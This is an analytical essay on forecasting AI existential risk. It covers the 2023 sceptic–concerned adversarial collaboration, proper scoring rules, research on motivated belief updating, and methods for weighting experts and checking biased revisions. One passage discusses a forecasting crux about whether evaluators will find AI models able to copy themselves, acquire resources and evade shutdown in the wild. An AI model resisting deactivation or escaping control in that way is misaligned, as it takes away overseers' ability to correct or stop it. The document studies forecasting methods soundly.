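The follow-up ran for eight weeks, from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended them, as did others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

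Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The organisers paid all participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

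Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also stepped in a few times when discussions on the project's online forum became combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and chose four for closer study.

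The table shows each group's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log odds, because the final medians, 20% and 0.12%, are still very far apart as judgements. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it would be misleading to say they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their estimates and four lowered them, while a sixth apparent increase only corrected a typing error.

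The project carried out some steps of an adversarial collaboration more fully than others. Participants restated opposing views, looked for tests together and recorded forecasts with the help of moderators. But none of the tests they chose could produce a result within eight weeks. The institute's researchers wrote the published report, taking suggestions from participants on how to interpret their disagreements. The report identifies participants only by aliases, so no adversary had to put their name to an unwelcome result.

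### The best shared crux

To find a question that would narrow the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated which crux would most reduce the expected disagreement in each of the 121 pairs. For 49 pairs, that crux was whether evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. No other crux ranked first for more than seven pairs.

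The wording of this crux is demanding. By 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a project with similar objectives must "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability" to devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

In the pair in the middle of the ranking, Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators reached this conclusion, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If evaluators did not reach it, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The two participants' combined forecasts give a 22% chance that evaluators would reach this conclusion.

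Rosenberg and colleagues report that resolving the crux would reduce the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points on average, or 5%. They got this figure by applying the expected percentage fall in their logarithmic measure of disagreement to the gap. A plain weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. By either calculation, the best shared question that 22 people found in two months would barely reduce a typical pair's disagreement.

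Some pairs would gain more, but the gain can depend heavily on whose forecast of the crux is right. Flint, a sceptic who put the risk at 1.1%, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave it 55%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would reduce this pair's disagreement by an expected 23%. They use the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which treats the finding as only about 10% likely. The expected reduction is about 27% with Flint's forecast but about 2% with Riley's, so Riley has little reason to expect the answer to bring the pair much closer.

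Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if evaluators found nothing by the deadline. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the sceptics considered it very unlikely. The median concerned participant's estimate would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants would take the finding as a sign that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had detected the abilities in time.

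The question stays open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators conclude sooner that a system has all three abilities it lists. A report that a model can copy itself in a controlled test would be only part of the evidence, because the wording requires all three abilities and refers to operation "in the wild". Incidents in which a system evades particular restrictions would not be enough either, unless an evaluator concluded from them that the system had all three.

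Even a clear positive answer could leave room for dispute. A sceptic with the alias James pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that it need not use them to harm anyone, and that finding them would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Because he said this in 2023, an organiser can treat it as part of his rule rather than an excuse.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

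The groups' estimates look much more alike when the question covers more kinds of harm and a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
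|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from each group's median probability that none of these outcomes would happen, so it need not equal the sum of the medians above it. The concerned group placed most of the danger in this century, while the sceptics expected much of it to come later. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

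Yet the groups agreed that very capable AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics thought such systems might still lack physical abilities, cost too much to deploy widely, or leave some important tasks to people. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

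Much of the apparent agreement comes from broadening the list of harms. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it was less than five times as high by the same date and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. In percentage points, however, the gap between the groups' 2100 forecasts was larger for the wider set of harms, rising from about 20 points to 27.

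This result would help an organiser choose questions, because two people who seem to hold opposite views about AI may both believe it could do terrible harm and differ mainly over how soon and how complete that harm would be. The result doesn't help with checking how they update, because nobody can score a forecast for the year 3023, and a forecaster can move the predicted harm from one century to another without being proved wrong.

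### Did the concerned participants' revisions show bias?

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe during the project, five left theirs unchanged, and none raised them. A sign test is a simple way to judge whether this could be due to chance, though it ignores the unchanged estimates and the size of each revision. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, all six would be downward with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Including the equally extreme case in which all six went up doubles this to 1 in 32, a p-value of about 0.03.

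The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it doesn't show that the participants revised their estimates because of what they wanted to believe. The test assumes that the six revisions were independent, but these participants were following the same news. GPT-4 had just become available, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the prospects for coordination and for slowing down research had improved. Without those three, only three revisions remain, and the sign test's p-value rises to 0.25.

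The other explanations do not suggest a common motive either. One participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which is hardly a more optimistic forecast. The sixth participant gave no reason.

The participants' conditional forecasts offer a rough check on whether policy news could explain a fall from 25% to 20%. One crux was about AI regulation by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 18% if that question resolved positively and about 28% if it did not. On those figures, someone would have to raise the chance of regulation from below 30% to about 80% to go from 25% to 20%. That seems a large change for two months of news. But individuals can update very differently from what the group medians imply, and participants were responding to wider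 changes in public attitudes as well as to the prospect of regulation.

Without a record of which outcome each participant preferred, even the direction of any bias is unclear. Political action could also have let people attached to their past warnings lower their estimates without conceding that their original argument was wrong, since the danger might have fallen because others heeded them.

### Why the two groups did not converge

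Lack of effort is the least convincing explanation. The sceptics spent more than twice as many hours as the concerned group, but their median moved less in log odds. At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both lists included the difficulty of killing every human, the shortage of real examples and the speed of recent progress.

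Misunderstanding may still have played some part. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out its first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The omission was central because the sceptics had argued the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The organisers judged the summaries themselves and did not directly ask participants during the project whether their opponents had understood them. Another exercise could let each participant mark the opponent's summary and send it back until it was right.

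Selection probably explains much of why participants changed their estimates so little. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% in a tournament designed to persuade them. People whom the usual arguments easily persuade were less likely to be in the group. The concerned participants were chosen partly because others thought they could present their side well. The project therefore gives a poor estimate of how far ordinary AI experts would move after eight weeks of discussion.

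The small expected effect of each crux also has an innocent explanation. As the institute points out, people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, because if they knew of one, they would probably disagree less already. None of the cruxes resolved during the project, so participants who kept their original views did not contradict what they had said about how they would update.

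The conditional forecasts showed how the two groups' worldviews differed. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, experts chosen by the concerned group would judge that there was a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. If superforecasters came to expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median estimate would rise to 0.75%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%.

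The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether this amounts to a general difference in outlook. One argued that the concerned group might be guilty of special pleading if it trusted long arguments only about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue. The institute suggests repeating the exercise on other subjects, which would help to settle the disagreement.

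Even if participants had agreed about the future, they would not always have agreed about the risk. They considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took rapid growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as evidence that dangerous AI was near. Both groups were split, so loyalty to a side can't fully explain the disagreement.

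Deference to peers could keep two groups in disagreement even if everyone in them is open to persuasion. The most informative question for each group was whether people who shared its views would change their minds. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's own estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. During the project, participants talked mainly to people from the other group, whose changes of mind counted for less, so each group may in effect have been waiting for its own members to move first. Such deference may be more than conformity, since a trusted colleague's change of mind may be a sign of new evidence.

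Rosenberg and colleagues also mention that motivated thinking may have played a role, but they did not measure anyone's motives. One commenter argued that the incentives were unequal, because members of the concerned group are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by going from 0.1% to 2%. This is plausible, but superforecasters could have motives too. They have a reputation for good judgement, and some may not want to be seen taking an apocalyptic prediction seriously. The commenter's account also suggests that concerned participants would resist lowering their estimates, but more than half of them lowered theirs.

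Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030. The institute could then show the same 22 people their recorded forecasts, ask for new estimates, and compare the revisions each person promised with the ones they made.

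## Scoring forecasts, including those that cannot be checked in time

Once a crux resolves, an organiser can also score the probability that each forecaster gave it. Expecting this score discourages forecasters from distorting that probability to hide a lopsided update rule, and might discourage wishful thinking more generally. But an exercise will end long before a question about 2100 resolves, so organisers need a substitute for the actual outcome.

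### The Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The **Brier score** is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

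Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. The expected penalty is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change p × (1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (r − p)², is the extra penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when r equals p.

The **logarithmic score** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 70% costs 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

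−p × log(r) − (1 − p) × log(1 − r)

This penalty falls as r rises to p and increases beyond it, so forecasters again do best by reporting honestly. The extra penalty for reporting r instead of p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Rosenberg and colleagues also used to rate cruxes.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

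### Why rare events are hard to score

Estimates of AI catastrophe are often low, and both scoring rules work poorly for low probabilities. The table shows the expected extra penalty for several false reports.

| True probability | Reported | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
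| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |

Under the Brier score, understating a 1% risk tenfold adds less than a hundredth as much to a forecaster's expected penalty as calling a 60% chance 50%. The logarithmic score penalises the two errors by similar amounts, which makes it the better choice for rare disasters. Organisers who use it have to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because the penalty for a wrong one is infinite.

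Even with the logarithmic score, it takes a long time to identify someone who understates rare risks. If the true probability is 1%, the event fails to happen 99 times out of 100, and each time a forecast of 0.1% scores slightly better than a forecast of 1%. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens and the understated forecasts score better. An organiser who gives a single prize for the best score therefore rewards understatement, even though the scoring rule is proper.

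People's answers are also least stable where scoring penalizes errors least. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. If the lower figure were right, a forecast of 5% would worsen the Brier score by only 0.0025.

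### Do people distort evidence less if they expect to learn the truth?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but their wishes may already have shaped those beliefs. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2022) tested whether people are less biased when they expect to find out whether they were right. At the Technical University of Munich, 200 participants worked through 15 puzzles like those in an intelligence test. Drobner put them in groups of four and asked how likely they thought they were to have come first, second, third and fourth. He told half of them that they would learn their true rank by the end of the session, and the other half that they would not. Each participant then learned whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and gave new probabilities.

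Drobner compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule required. The table shows how strongly actual revisions rose with the required ones. A value of 1 means they rose by the same amount, and 0 means the strength of the news made no difference.

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Would not learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Would learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 |

After bad news, participants who were not going to learn their rank lowered their expected position by roughly a third of a rank, almost regardless of how strong the news was. They also rated the test as more important for studies and careers if they had received good news. Participants who were going to learn their rank showed neither pattern. An AI expert who decides after an unwelcome result that the experiment was never informative may be doing something similar.

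The accuracy payments can't explain the difference, because they were tiny and the same for both groups. The prize was €2, and under the usual version of Drobner's payment method, misstating a probability by ten percentage points would have cost a participant at most about one cent on average.

The result is only suggestive, since each of the four figures comes from just 50 people. The difference between good and bad news was highly significant among people who would not learn their rank (p = 0.004) but not among those who would (p = 0.73). The fair test compares these two differences directly, and a calculation from Drobner's standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.07. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of Drobner's findings and found no coding errors. That supports his calculations, but confirming the effect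 would require new participants.

The idea could help explain why psychologists find a preference for good news more often than economists do. Drobner lists 15 psychology and neuroscience studies, mostly about illnesses and other future misfortunes, in which participants could not expect to learn the answer during the experiment. Fourteen found optimistic updating. Coutts told his participants that they would learn the truth, and found the opposite.

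Drobner compared only an immediate answer with no answer, but most AI cruxes take months or years to resolve. *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, by Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, reports asymmetric updating in a similar experiment where participants learned their true rank four weeks later. If a four-week wait is enough to bring the bias back, expecting a crux to resolve in 2030 will probably do little to reduce forecasters' bias today.

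### Does paying for accuracy help?

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) studied what people see when one possible answer is frightening. In the first of its five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds, a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock. A wishful thinker would tend to see the harmless tilt, and so be right less often when the dangerous one appeared.

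The next three experiments took place online and used the loss of money as the threat. The table shows how much less accurate participants were when the threatening pattern appeared, along with the bonuses they could earn for a correct answer.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Fall in accuracy | Low and high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch | 60 | Shock | 4.1 points | €1, €20 |
| One tilted patch | 221 | Loss | 16.6 points | £0.10, £8 |
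| Eight tilted patches | 426 | Loss | 4.3 points | £0.05, £10 |
| Coloured dots | 407 | Loss | 8.5 points | £0.05, £10 |

The larger bonus did not significantly reduce wishful thinking overall in any of these experiments, even when it was 200 times the smaller one. Participants noticed it, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder. In the second experiment, wishful thinking cost them an expected £0.87 when the high bonus was at stake, about ten minutes' pay on the website that recruited them. Engelmann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' overoptimism about their own team.

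Payment reduced wishful thinking only where extra effort could produce better evidence. In the dot task, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. The higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. The ambiguity of the evidence affected wishful thinking in every experiment. In the shock experiment, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for the clearest patterns and 8 for the hardest.

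These results suggest that an organiser should pay forecasters for research time as well as for accuracy. Money seems to reduce bias by getting people to look harder for evidence, with little effect on how fairly they weigh what they have already seen. Much of the evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, and further reading may not make it much clearer on the most distant questions.

The fifth experiment may explain why Barron and Coutts found no effect of money. It offered 600 people the same possible earnings, but described them to half as losses from a starting sum and to the other half as gains. The loss group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points, while the gain group leaned about 5 points the other way. Barron's and Coutts's participants stood to win money, whereas an AI catastrophe is something to fear. But judging a flashed image seconds before a possible shock is very different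 from estimating a risk decades away, and an expert may feel no anxiety while estimating that risk.

### The missing answer in 2100

An organiser could promise to score a forecast in 2101, but many of the forecasters will be dead by then, and the rest have little reason to care about such a distant payment. If the event is human extinction, deferred payment also creates an incentive to lie, since nobody collects anything in the futures where it happens. If a forecaster believes the probability is p, reports r, and cares only about payments they could receive, their expected Brier penalty shrinks to (1 − p) × r², so their best report is 0% whatever they believe.

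In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, so an advantage on one long-range subject does not guarantee an advantage on another. A panel on AI can't wait 25 years for such results, so organisers look for something they can score now.

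### Carrying over a record from near-term questions

When forecasts cannot be checked in time, the most direct substitute is to score people on questions that resolve soon and give more credence to the distant forecasts of those who do well. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included near-term questions partly to test whether this works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

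Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Three of the four questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

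| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

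The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

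Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. An organiser who scores people mainly on such questions will reward those who update too little, and may then trust them on a subject where large changes are the main concern. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

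The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organiser who gave more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore have had no consistent reason to raise or lower the group's estimates.

Near-term skill could still matter for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure individual skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation towards zero, and most of the participants were already capable forecasters. Many of the questions were not about AI. The results on the four AI questions also do not establish that experts are right about extinction, on which their estimate was much higher than the superforecasters'. The two camps in the 2023 project largely agreed that very capable AI would exist by 2100 but still disagreed about whether it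 would cause a catastrophe.

More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Sarma and colleagues recommend getting feedback sooner by running frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and keeping separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Such records can at least show which groups learn from being wrong about AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

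### Weighting experts with Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model weights each expert by their record of accuracy. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer a set of calibration questions, often ten to twenty, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time if the expert is well calibrated.

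The model measures how far the actual shares, s, depart from the expected shares, e. For N questions, it calculates

2 × N × the sum over the four ranges of s × log(s/e)

and finds the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. Multiplying it by a second score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, produces the weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

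Suppose two experts answer 20 questions each. For the first expert, the true answer falls below the low value on two questions, above the high value on two, and in each of the two middle ranges on eight. This expert is slightly overconfident, since only two answers in total should have fallen outside, but the calibration score is a respectable 0.62. For the second expert, five answers fall in each of the four ranges, so half fall outside, and the calibration score is about 0.00014. This expert's opinion would get almost no weight, even if the ranges were several times narrower.

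Organisers have used the model in many fields, including nuclear safety and volcanic hazards. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They repeatedly calculated weights from most of the calibration questions and tested the weighted forecasts on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and precision, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. This is good evidence that the weights improve forecasts on similar questions, but the test questions were also calibration questions, and none asked about an unprecedented event many decades away.

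For AI risk, an organiser would have to find calibration questions that draw on the same judgement as the ultimate question. Experts could estimate next year's spending on AI chips or the number of reported incidents, but doing this well may not require any insight into whether advanced AI can be controlled. The near-zero correlations from the 2022 tournament are a reason for caution.

The model is also designed to detect overconfidence, not motivated updating. Experts could answer calibration questions carefully because they have no stake in the answers, earn a high weight, and then give a wishful estimate for 2100 that nobody will check. Organisers can reduce this risk by including calibration questions where experts would prefer one answer, such as whether a leading AI model will pass a safety test. They can then see whether an expert's errors lean towards the preferred answers.

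### Scoring people on what others will say

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score forecasts in weeks rather than decades by using other forecasters' judgement in place of the missing outcome. The organiser divides participants into two groups that can't communicate and scores each person on how close their answer comes to the other group's median.

The case for this method is that forecasters must predict what capable strangers will conclude from the same evidence, while those strangers try to predict the forecasters' conclusions. If the groups cannot coordinate, the natural answer for them to converge on is the one the evidence best supports. Careful research should then improve a forecaster's score, and a forecaster whose private hopes have distorted their view will lose points.

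Ezra Karger and co-workers proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 and tested it on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasts under it were about as accurate as forecasts under an ordinary proper scoring rule. This is encouraging, but those questions concerned the near future, where base rates and recent news can guide both groups to the same answer. The groups might agree about extinction by 2100 for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

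The main objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards conformity. Suppose a researcher believes that the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 2%. She scores best by answering 2%, and the organiser never learns the evidence or argument that led her to 10%. Honest reporting is a stable outcome if everyone expects it, but so is reporting 1% if everyone expects everyone else to say 1%. The method therefore penalises a bias that one person has but rewards a bias that both groups share. Scoring people against a group with very different views doesn't solve this. A sceptic in the 2023 project who had to match the concerned group's median would have reported 20%, which shows only that the sceptic knew what the other group thought.

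Organisers can record the researcher's 10% by asking for her own belief as well as her prediction of other people's answers, although only the prediction earns a score. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that participants in the 2022 tournament could earn rewards for accuracy on near-term questions and for predicting other participants' forecasts on long-run ones.

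The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a related scheme that tries to avoid rewarding conformity. Participants give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer then scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of a panel say that the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, but the panel had predicted that only 15% would. Those who gave this answer score log(30/15), or 0.69, and everyone else scores log(70/85), or −0.19. This scoring encourages honesty because people who hold a view usually think it is more common than others do, so they expect the panel to underestimate how many share it. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the share giving each answer.

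The proof that honesty is optimal assumes a large panel whose members would agree if they had the same information. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants exchanged arguments for two months and barely changed their views, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The scheme is also difficult to explain, so participants may have to trust the organiser that honesty is their best strategy. Like reciprocal scoring, it rewards people for honestly reporting a belief even if they reached it through wishful thinking.

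### When a prediction about a panel is mistaken for a probability

Scoring people on what others will say can also make the published results hard to interpret. The first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. People may disagree in 2030 about which description fits, so the institute asked about something it could count, the percentage of panellists who would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched the world. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23% of panellists, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

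Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Consider a respondent who does give rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if progress is in fact rapid, and 20% to choose it if not. The institute scored answers by squared error, under which her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities:

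0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If the institute had scored answers by absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two shares. Her belief about AI is the same under both scoring rules, and neither rule makes 23% her best answer.

Few respondents to a long survey probably did this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and one respondent said that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted a vote, so nobody can tell exactly what the 23% measures.

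People who worked on the survey defended the question, saying that they wanted one they could score and that asking about the whole panel helps to separate one stubborn expert's opinion from the general view. One of them added that the criticism did not much affect the results, because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. The critics acknowledged that they were disputing only one of the 18 questions. By early December, the institute had corrected the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

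Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents had no option for anything slower. A member of the research team replied that the phrase "best matching" covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

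One critic suggested asking respondents for their own probability of each scenario, and separately for the probability that that scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The institute could then publish respondents' own probabilities as their beliefs and score only their predictions about the panel. Nothing would reward respondents for getting their own probabilities right, but readers would at least know what the numbers meant.

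## How to check an exercise for biased revision

Organisers can examine how forecasters revise an estimate about 2100, even though no one can score it during the exercise. They can compare each revision with a recorded promise, look for revisions that were predictable, and compare groups that received different evidence.

### The share of the promised update

If a forecaster has recorded an update rule, the organiser can calculate how much of the committed update they made:

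share = (log odds after the result − log odds before it) ÷ (promised log odds − log odds before it)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and promises to raise it to 20% if a test for deception has an alarming result. The result is alarming, but the forecaster raises the estimate only to 14%. In log odds, the promised move was 0.81 and the actual move was 0.38, so the forecaster made 47% of the promised update. Before a second test, the forecaster promises to lower the estimate from 14% to 8% if the result is reassuring. The result is reassuring, and the forecaster makes the full promised update.

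This forecaster updated fully on the good news but less than half as much as they should have on the bad news. By their own likelihood ratios, the two results together should have raised the estimate from 10% to about 12%, but it fell to 8%.

The organiser does not need to judge the true risk or the strength of either result, because the forecaster supplied both. But the measure does not detect bias in the rule itself. It also exaggerates small deviations when the promised update is small. Someone who promises to go from 10% to 10.5%, but goes to 11%, has made 196% of the promised update with an overshoot of only half a percentage point. It is therefore better to divide the total of everyone's actual updates on alarming results by the total of their promised updates, then do the same for reassuring results. If the panellists hope for different results, the organiser should instead group each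 person's updates by whether they had said they would welcome the result.

The "before" estimate has to be recent. Suppose someone else makes the same promise in January, to go from 10% to 20% if the result is alarming, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25. By June, unrelated good news has lowered their estimate to 7%. When the alarming result arrives, they apply the full ratio and go to about 14.5%. An organiser who compares that with January's 10% will calculate a share of 52% and suspect bias, although the person kept the promise exactly. Organisers should therefore ask for a new estimate just before they disclose a result, and apply the recorded ratio to that estimate to work out the promised update.

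A single shortfall is weak evidence because a person's answers to the same question vary from day to day. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds, so that a forecaster whose settled view is 10% usually says between 8% and 13%. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.42, about as large as the shortfall in the example. Averaging over many people reduces this noise. Organisers also need many results, since a whole panel may fall short on one result only because the actual result was less clear than the hypothetical version.

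The alarming and reassuring results should also be similarly strong. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the bad news in an exercise came from one strong result and the good news from several weak ones, forecasters could appear to resist bad news even if they had no preference for either kind.

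### Revisions should not be predictable

Other tests don't require a recorded promise. By the coherence equation, the average of a forecaster's possible later estimates should equal today's estimate, so increases and decreases should cancel out over many revisions.

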